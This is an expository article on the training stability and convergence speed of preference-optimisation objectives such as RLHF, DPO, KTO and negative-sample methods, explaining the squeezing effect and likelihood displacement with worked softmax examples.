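# Training stability and convergence speed of preference optimisation and negative-sample objectives

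## The objectives compared, and how stability and speed are measured

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about its answers, most often of the kind "answer A is better than answer B". Developers first train a network to predict text from a very large body of documents (pretraining), then train it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Preference optimisation comes after both stages. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) recounts that it became widely known through the release of ChatGPT. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) followed in May 2023 and does not use reinforcement learning. A related group of methods trains the model to be less likely to produce answers that an outside label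 marks as wrong, harmful or private.

Some runs of these methods improve smoothly and level off, while others stall or end with a model that writes gibberish. Part of the difference comes from the objective, the formula that training minimises or maximises. But papers that change the objective often also change the source of the training answers and the amount of computing. It is hard to assess a claim that one method is "more stable" or "faster" without separating the effects of these changes.

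### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Papers often call $\pi_\theta$ the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Products of many numbers below one are tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69. If training lowers an answer's log-probability by 5, the answer becomes roughly 150 times less likely.

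A loss is a number computed from the model's probabilities on training data, where lower is better. In pretraining and SFT, the loss is the negative log-probability of the text to imitate. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The probabilities of all answers depend on the same parameters, so a step computed from one answer also changes the probabilities of answers that were not in the batch.

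Most of the objectives below also use a reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after SFT. The usual measure of how far training has moved away from it is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over answers sampled from the trained model, so estimating the KL divergence properly means generating text.

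### From comparisons to RLHF and DPO

A comparison between two answers is not yet something to maximise. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

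The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose". The chance is 50% when there is no gap and about 88% when the gap is 2. Adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt does not change the chance.

RLHF first trains a separate reward model $r_\phi$ on the comparisons, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. It then trains the language model to produce answers with a high reward, at a price for leaving the reference model:

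$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this term keeps the model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from settling on a few high-reward answers.

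Two algorithms are common in the literature for this step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples answers and updates the model towards those with better-than-expected reward. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes, it also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities so that a very large change brings no further gain. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but replaces PPO's extra network for predicting reward with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.

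DPO starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which comes out in two parts: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the best model's probability and the reference model's, and a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Both parts then go into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters there, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The first part remains. With the model under training in the place of $\pi^*$, it becomes the "implicit reward" of an answer,

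$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss is the reward model's loss with this quantity in place of $r_\phi$, which makes it a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average runs over a dataset of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. The gradient is

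$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step therefore pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The downward push is the negative gradient, which causes most of the problems described in later sections. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so pairs the model has already learned have little effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

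The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is enough data. The two methods can still behave quite differently during training and stop at different points before reaching that optimum.

### What the labels say

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt and a verdict between them. Such data are scarce and costly, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is easy to collect. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built an objective for that kind of label, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It takes its form from prospect theory, the psychological account on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more keenly than gains. The loss is

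$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

with $r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The factor $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a desirable answer and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. In place of the rejected answer that serves as the yardstick in DPO, KTO measures each answer against the model's general drift. If the model makes a good answer likelier by some blunt change that also raises the KL divergence, $z_0$ rises too and the loss does not improve. Sampling would make $z_0$ slow to compute,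 so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with the wrong answers from the same batch, replaces negative estimates with zero, and treats the result as a constant when it takes the gradient.

The curve $\sigma$ is flat at both ends, so an answer with an extreme implicit reward in either direction contributes almost nothing to the update. This helps when the label is wrong. However, the paper acknowledges that the model may also fail to learn from examples that are hard but necessary.

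How KTO weighs losses against gains is easy to misread from the name. By default $\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$, with no loss aversion at all. For uneven data, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ count the desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$\frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U} \in \left[1, \tfrac{3}{2}\right]$$

With one good answer for every ten bad ones, the recommended range is $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15, which gives the good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding the worst answers matters more, the suggestion is to give the bad answers more total weight instead.

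In their tests, the same 7-billion-parameter model was trained for one pass over UltraFeedback, a set of AI-rated answers. It then scored 53.5 with KTO and 40.0 with DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. KTO still reached 50.0 when trained on only one answer from each pair. Their variants of KTO reveal more about stability. When they replaced the curve $\sigma$ with a straight line, so that the push never faded, the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1. The data were the same in both cases, so the drop came from the shape of the loss. It is less certain how far KTO's advantage over DPO generalises. Lambert judges that the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

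Some objectives need only bad answers. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the ordinary prediction loss on them. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes NPO, which is the DPO loss with the preferred answer removed. Negative sample reinforcement (NSR) updates the model only on its own incorrect sampled answers. Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) also needs human labels only for bad answers, but it contrasts those answers with unlabelled samples from the model itself, which act as anchors.

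*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) groups NSR, D2O, NPO and KTO as evidence that negative signals carry more information than positive ones, and cites KTO's loss-averse weighting as support. The paper offers no experiments, and KTO fits the group poorly because it also trains on good labels and its default weighting is neutral, not loss-averse. "Negative-only" is better understood as a matter of degree. Plain GA uses only bad answers, while NPO adds a reference model and D2O adds self-generated anchors. Unlearning methods, which aim to remove particular training data from a model, commonly add an ordinary loss on text the model should retain. That text serves as positive examples, although nobody has labelled it as preferred. KTO can work with very few good answers. With 90% of them discarded, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart.

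### Where the answers come from

Training is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained and off-policy when they come from another source, such as a different model or an earlier version. Lambert points out that "on-policy" in reinforcement learning means answers from exactly the current model, while in preference tuning people often use it more loosely to include answers from the checkpoint at which training began. The original DPO recipe samples both answers from the reference model, so it is on-policy in the loose sense but off-policy in the strict sense after the first update. Much recent practice is off-policy in both senses. For example, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, were trained on preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. PPO and GRPO sample new answers during training,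 though the model that writes the answers can be a few updates behind the one that learns from them. *DeepSeekMath* makes a single update after each round of sampling, which leaves almost no lag.

The loss does not determine whether a method trains on new answers from the current model or on a fixed dataset. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to new answers from the current model. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead ran PPO's clipped loss on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama, though it remained sensitive to its settings. A study that compares ordinary DPO with ordinary PPO therefore changes both the loss and the source of the answers, and its result alone cannot show which of them mattered.

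### Signs of stability

Training is stable if the model improves without sudden breakdowns and repeat runs give similar results. Researchers judge stability from several measurements.

Variation across random seeds is the most direct measure of stability. The seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using four seeds. Two runs collapsed to 7.7% accuracy and the other two reached 43–47%, so the mean of 26.4% is far from the result of any run. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), by contrast, the overall scores of models trained on preference data with five seeds had a standard deviation of only about 0.003. The tasks and models differ too much to draw a conclusion about GRPO from this comparison, but it shows how little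 a single run, or an average reported without its spread, can establish.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, and a sudden spike in it often precedes training problems. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) tracks the norm for a family of preference-learning methods based on game theory and finds that it stayed between roughly 10 and 50 throughout. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which concerns an image generator, reports steady gradients over 300 passes for every variant except the one with a purely negative reward, whose gradient norm spiked early. That variant also reached the lowest rate of unsafe images but lost much of its general image quality, so it would have looked like the best run if judged by safety score alone. Many training programs clip long gradients before using them, which limits the damage from a spike but doesn't remove its cause.

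The KL divergence from the reference model measures drift. A model must drift to learn, so drift alone is not a fault. In the game-theory experiments, the KL divergence rose steadily but stayed bounded. A fast rise is worrying when the model's ability also falls. Zhang and colleagues observed this with GA, where the model moved rapidly away from its starting point, its general usefulness dropped to zero, and its output turned to gibberish. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) goes further than most work in quantifying smoothness. It reports the average KL divergence over time, the size of the jumps in the PPO objective between checkpoints, the spread of the reward scores, and the fluctuation of the model's entropy, each over three seeds.

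Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. A steady fall means that the model is concentrating on fewer answers.

For any loss built on pairs, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers should be plotted separately. DPO depends only on the gap between them, which can widen while both fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues give a practical version of this check for KTO. If the learning rate is too high, the implicit rewards of good and bad answers decline together, whereas in a healthy run only the rewards of bad answers decline.

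The last measure is quality on prompts and tests not used in training. Lambert's rule of thumb is that scores on stable, knowledge-heavy tests hardly change in a sound run, and that a drop of 10 to 20 points means something in the set-up is broken. When the Olmo 3 team ran the same models repeatedly, the standard deviation of scores was 0.22 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A one-point gain on GPQA from a new objective may therefore be due to chance.

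### What "faster" counts

Convergence speed measures how much of some resource a method uses to reach a target, and papers differ in which resource and target they choose. The resource may be gradient steps, human labels, answers generated by the model, or total compute. The target may be a low training loss, a given level of quality on held-out prompts, or a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Many theorems concern stationary points, but users care about quality, and a model can reach either one without the other.

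Measures of labelled data, generated answers and computing time often disagree about which method is more efficient. On the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO with one answer per prompt used 72% less data than DPO and won 63.1% of comparisons against a fixed set of answers, where DPO won 60.0%. The error margins of nearly four points overlap, so this is good evidence that KTO saves on labels but only weak evidence that it produces better answers. GRPO needs no human label per answer when a program can check the result, but it has to generate many answers. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 for every question. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a full sweep of learning rates with DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each job. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which the team lost to stability problems, and a later extension ran for another 21 days on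 224 GPUs. These stages had different aims, so the figures can't be used to rank the two objectives.

Tuning each method also takes compute. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best one for DPO, so running two methods at the same learning rate for the same number of steps is not necessarily a fair comparison.

### Why loss curves do not compare

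The training loss is nearly useless for comparing objectives, although it is the easiest quantity to plot. Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to both the preferred and the rejected answer to a prompt. After some training, the model assigns −45 to the preferred answer and −65 to the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, and for KTO with $\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$, the losses are as follows.

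| Loss | At the start | After training | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues define it | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0 |
| DPO divided by $\beta$, as Zhang and colleagues define it | 6.93 | 1.27 | 0 |
| KTO, averaged over the two answers | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| GA on the rejected answer | −40 | −65 | none |

Every row describes the same model at the same two moments. The DPO loss has fallen by more than four fifths and the KTO loss by less than a third, but neither method is ahead, because both losses are computed on the same model. The first two rows are the same objective up to a constant factor, which some papers include and others leave out. The GA loss has no lower bound, so it can keep falling for as long as the model keeps getting worse. The DPO loss also doesn't show that the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely. This does show up in the KTO loss on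 the preferred answer alone, which rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The average KTO loss falls only because the likelihood of the rejected answer fell further.

A fair comparison needs a measure that is independent of the objectives being compared. Rafailov and colleagues used one in a small experiment on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and every 100 steps they plotted the model's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO gave the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with PPO that had access to the true reward. Lambert notes that several later comparisons, some with controlled data, found reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO. This kind of plot doesn't show how much time and computing each point took, and it requires knowing the true reward, which is unknown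 for most of what people ask of a language model.

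## Where probability goes when an answer is pushed down

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so when a negative gradient makes one token less likely, the others together gain what it loses. Which tokens gain depends mostly on how likely the penalised token was beforehand. In the worst case, only the most likely token gains, and reasonable alternatives lose probability along with the penalised one.

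### One step on a softmax

At each position a language model computes one number for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, called a logit and written $z_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \log p(y) = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating the second expression gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p(y), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_v} = -p(v) \quad \text{for } v \neq y$$

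A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p(y)$ moves the logits against these derivatives:

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1 - p(y)), \qquad z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\, p(v)$$

The same step can be split into two changes. One raises every logit, including that of $y$, by $\eta$ times its token's probability, and the other lowers the logit of $y$ by $\eta$. The first change sharpens the distribution because it raises the logits of the most likely tokens most. The second moves probability from $y$ to the other tokens. If $y$ had almost no probability to begin with, there is little to move, and the step does almost nothing except sharpen the distribution.

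Take four options with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step size of 1.

| Option | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises those of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. A's probability rises by about 0.08. D's was only 0.01 to begin with, so nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which nobody had labelled as bad. Pushing down A lowers its logit by 0.40 and raises those of B, C and D by 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. All three gain probability, and the distribution spreads out.

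For small steps there is a simple rule for who gains. The change in an option's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the average change over all options, weighted by probability. An option $v$ other than $y$ therefore gains only if

$$p(v) > \sum_u p(u)^2 - p(y)$$

The sum of squares is 0.46. When D is the target, the threshold for gaining probability is 0.45, and only A exceeds it. When A is the target, the threshold is below zero, so every other answer gains. A, the most likely answer, can gain even when the target is not rare. With B as the target, the threshold is 0.16, and a step of size 1 raises A to 0.81 while C and D both lose probability.

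### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this pattern the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They analysed a logistic regression model, which is a softmax on top of fixed input features, and proved that a step penalising one option always lowers that option's probability and always raises the probability of the most likely of the other options.

They also describe several trends that generally hold. Unlikely options tend to lose probability. Other options lose more when the distribution is already peaked, and when the penalised option was already unlikely. The rule above accounts for both, since a peaked distribution has a larger sum of squares and a small $p(y)$ subtracts little from that sum. The leader also tends to gain more when the penalised option is less likely, but not always. In the example with four options, A gains more from a push on B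 than from a push on D.

The simulation used 50 options. When all had a probability near 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. When the model instead favoured options 5 to 11, penalising the strongest of these moved its probability to other favourites, and the remaining options barely changed. Penalising an option with a probability of about 0.00001 sharply raised the top option and lowered everything else, including the other favourites. This effect was stronger with 1,000 options.

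Language models are close to this last case. Their vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens, and at most positions only a few are plausible. A rejected answer written by a person or another model is also likely to contain tokens to which the model being trained assigns low probability.

### How training on one answer changes another

So far the logits belong to a single position. To follow an update to other prompts and answers, Ren and Sutherland split its effect into three factors:

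$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

The formula approximates how training on input $x_u$ with answer $y_u$ changes the model's predictions for another input $x_o$. It leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$.

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $x_u$. For SFT, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct token. It gives the update its direction and strength, and it shrinks as the model learns the answer.

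The empirical neural tangent kernel, $\mathcal{K}$, measures how strongly the two inputs are coupled. It is the product of the logit gradients at $x_o$ and $x_u$, so it is large when the logits at both inputs depend on the same parameters in similar ways.

$\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the weighted average change, as in the rule above, so that the probabilities still sum to one.

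For example, training a small image classifier on a picture of a handwritten 4 also raises the probability it assigns to "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike and $\mathcal{K}$ between them is large.

For language models the input includes the part of the answer already written, and the effects of all the tokens add up. DPO has two such terms with opposite signs, one for each answer:

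$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\,\big(\mathcal{K}^{+}\mathcal{G}^{+} - \mathcal{K}^{-}\mathcal{G}^{-}\big)$$

Both $\mathcal{G}^{+}$ and $\mathcal{G}^{-}$ contain $\beta$ and the DPO weight.

The account assumes that the relative strength of these couplings stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly for the digit classifier. The calculation takes too much compute for language models, so they used a lower bound derived from the observed changes in probability.

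### SFT and off-policy DPO in practice

They then trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. The data were 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH, a collection of dialogues with a preferred and a rejected answer, and 5,000 from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probability of 14 kinds of answer, including the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of each, answers to other questions, and shuffled words.

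During SFT, the average log-probability of the preferred answers rose from about −130 to −90. Paraphrases gained a little at first and then declined. The decomposition explains this well. Coupling to the target raises the probability of similar answers early on, but this effect weakens as the model learns the target, and the constraint that probabilities sum to one then lowers it. Shuffled words, which have almost no coupling to the target, fell from the start. Preferred answers to other training questions kept rising even when paired with the wrong prompt, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is one source of hallucination.

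Off-policy DPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers, as intended, but made both less likely. The drop in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. Paraphrases and unrelated text also became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland fed the model the preferred answer one token at a time and recorded the log-probability of its top choice at each position. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes over the data), a larger gain than SFT had produced on the answers it was training. Because the top choice can change between checks, the sum measures how peaked the predictions are, not the probability of a fixed answer.

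More evidence comes from runs that used zero, one or ten epochs of SFT before DPO, with the same learning rate for both. Nearly every tracked answer lost probability faster once DPO began, and the decline was steeper after longer SFT. Longer SFT makes the model's distribution more peaked and the rejected answer less likely, the two conditions under which squeezing should be strong. Even random word sequences lost probability quickly, although they resemble neither training answer.

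A serious objection, which Ren and Sutherland acknowledge, is that DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. If the two pushes are equally strong and apply to the same context, the general rise in the logits cancels, leaving $+\eta$ on the preferred token and $-\eta$ on the rejected one. The ratio between the probabilities of any two other tokens then stays the same, so there is no squeezing.

In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) replies that the contexts match only until the answers diverge. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the first differing tokens are predicted from the same context, but later tokens are not. He tested this on a toy model with 16 tokens that predicts each token from the previous one. Training it on random sequences as positive examples flattened its predictions. Adding an equal number of random negative sequences made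 them more peaked. The toy model shows that squeezing can still occur with paired updates, but not how much of the decline in a real DPO run is due to squeezing.

### Training on both answers first

If the problem comes from pushing down answers that are already unlikely, making those answers more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then DPO as usual. The rejected answers then have high probability when DPO starts pushing them down.

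The test of the modified procedure used the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 5,000 Anthropic-HH examples and two epochs of SFT. Two other language models compared the resulting model's answers with those of a baseline that had SFT on preferred answers only. The table gives the share of comparisons that the modified procedure won.

| DPO epochs | Judge: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judge: Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
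| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the modified model was slightly worse than the baseline, as expected after training on rejected answers. It outperformed the baseline after DPO, and its top-choice probability was lower, so the change reduced peakedness as intended.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The two judges disagree by up to 14 points, and a result of 51.5% over about 1,000 comparisons is indistinguishable from a tie. The comparisons also left out degenerate answers, such as endlessly repeated phrases, which Ren and Sutherland say were less common with their method. Adding the rejected answers also doubles the number of SFT examples per epoch. A baseline with the same number of SFT updates would have shown how much of the gain came from extra training.

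### The gradient of p and the gradient of log p

A loss can also lower the probability $p(y)$ itself instead of its logarithm. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla p(y) = p(y)\, \nabla \log p(y)$$

A step on $p(y)$ therefore lowers the logit of $y$ by $\eta\, p(y)(1-p(y))$ and raises the logit of each other option $v$ by $\eta\, p(y)\,p(v)$. For option D, the step is 100 times smaller than before, so the probabilities barely change, ending at 0.601, 0.300, 0.090 and 0.0099. For option A, the step still has a clear effect and gives 0.50, 0.38, 0.10 and 0.011.

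*GAW-PO* (2026) measures the difference by summing the absolute values of the gradient over all logits. For $\log p(y)$, this sum is $2(1-p(y))$, which is largest for the most unlikely tokens. Multiplying the gradient by $p(y)$ changes the sum to $2p(y)(1-p(y))$, which is largest at $p(y)=1/2$ and falls to zero as $p(y)$ approaches 0 or 1.

Most of the common losses use the logarithm of the answer's probability, $\log \pi$. SFT and GA use it directly. DPO and KTO multiply its gradient by a weight, but that weight depends on how the model compares with its reference, so an answer that was improbable from the start can still receive a strong push.

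PPO and GRPO follow the same pattern, even though their losses contain the ratio $p(y)/p_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under the model that generated the sample. *UP* (2026) shows that the gradient of this ratio is the ratio times the gradient of $\log p(y)$. On the first update after sampling, the ratio is 1, so the factor $p(y)$ cancels and only the gradient of $\log p(y)$ remains. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same form for GRPO. The term for the sampled token is a weight times $1-p(y)$, and the term for each other token $v$ is minus the same weight times $p(v)$.

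Papers on negative training often mix the two forms. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes the NSR loss in terms of $p(y)$, so its gradients contain the extra factor $p(y)$. When it extends the analysis to PPO and GRPO, it lists clipping, the KL term and the treatment of rewards as the differences, but not the division by $p_{\text{old}}(y)$, which removes the factor. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) includes the factor in the squeezing effect it attributes to Ren and Sutherland, although their derivation doesn't have it. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) starts from the ratio but also leaves out the denominator, and reports logit rises proportional to $p(y)\,p(v)$. All three are right about how the gain is divided among the alternatives, because the shares are the same in both forms. But the factor determines whether penalising an unlikely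 token does any harm, so conclusions about that harm don't carry over from one form to the other.

Some methods deliberately restore a similar factor. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces squeezing in logistic regression and shrinks the gradient when the target is extremely unlikely. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) examines a version of SFT that multiplies the loss by $p(y)$ and treats that factor as a constant. This is a drawback when the training answer is good, because the model hardly learns from a correct token to which it assigns very low probability.

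### What on-policy sampling changes

Reinforcement learning aims to raise the average reward, $\sum_y p(y)R(y)$. Its exact gradient does contain the factor:

$$\nabla \sum_y p(y)R(y) = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)$$

The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, estimates this sum by sampling answers from the current model and computing $R(y)\nabla \log p(y)$ for each. How often an answer is sampled accounts for the factor $p(y)$. Option D is sampled only about once in 100 draws, but when it is, its low probability doesn't scale down the update, and the distribution sharpens as in the table.

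If every sampled option receives the same penalty, these effects balance out over many draws. A is drawn 60% of the time, and each push on A spreads probability to the others. For small steps, this exactly offsets the sharpening from pushes on less likely options, because $\sum_y p(y)\,(p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v=y]) = 0$ for every $v$, where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 if $v$ is $y$ and 0 otherwise. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) restates the general result that adding a constant to all rewards leaves the expected on-policy gradient unchanged. The effects do not balance out on a fixed dataset in which D is always the rejected answer.

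Individual updates can still go wrong, especially with long answers. Suppose the model gives a combined probability of 2% at every position to tokens that are each very unlikely. A sampled answer of 500 tokens would contain about ten of them. If the answer is wrong and the penalty covers all its tokens, each of these ten receives nearly the maximum downward push.

When the answers come from another model $\pi_b$, multiplying each gradient by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_b(y \mid x)$ corrects the average gradient. An answer that the trained model would almost never write then has almost no influence. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) warns that this ratio can grow or shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, which is why practical systems compute it token by token. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* keeps a substantial gradient on good answers even when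 the model gives them low probability, so the model can still learn them. The weight on bad answers must be able to fall to zero, because otherwise the objective has no upper limit.

PPO's ratio offers weaker protection. If several updates reuse the same samples, the ratio of a penalised token falls below 1, which weakens the downward push on that token until clipping removes the push. Ren and Sutherland infer from this that PPO avoids large negative gradients on unlikely outputs. Their inference holds only for tokens that have become unlikely since they were sampled, because a token that was already unlikely when sampled starts with a ratio of 1 like any other.

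On-policy sampling should therefore reduce squeezing, and Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason on-policy DPO often outperforms off-policy DPO. They didn't test this explanation, since they probed only off-policy DPO. They left out on-policy DPO because its training answers change from one generation to the next.

### Shared parameters

Real updates change shared parameters, not the free logits of a single context. In logistic regression one can still work out the consequences exactly. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of features for input $x$. A step that penalises $y$ at $x_u$ changes the logit of token $v$ at another input $x_o$ by

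$$\eta\; \phi(x_o)\cdot\phi(x_u)\;\big(p(v \mid x_u) - \mathbf{1}[v=y]\big)$$

The change at $x_o$ is the change at $x_u$ scaled by the similarity of the two inputs. Tokens that were likely at $x_u$ therefore also rise at $x_o$, whether or not they fit there. At $x_u$, the scale is the squared length of the feature vector, so the same learning rate can produce a small or large step depending on the features.

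Training a full language model also changes the features. $\mathcal{K}$ can then mix the effects on different tokens, so the proof that the most likely alternative gains probability no longer applies. *ProFit* (2026) partly extends the analysis from logits to parameters. It proves that the parameter gradient of $\log p(y)$ has a length of at least $\gamma(1-p(y))$, provided that the parameters can move the logits in every direction with a minimum strength $\gamma$. This lower bound does not establish the paper's conclusion that less likely tokens inevitably produce larger gradients, because the gradient for a likely token may be far above its bound.

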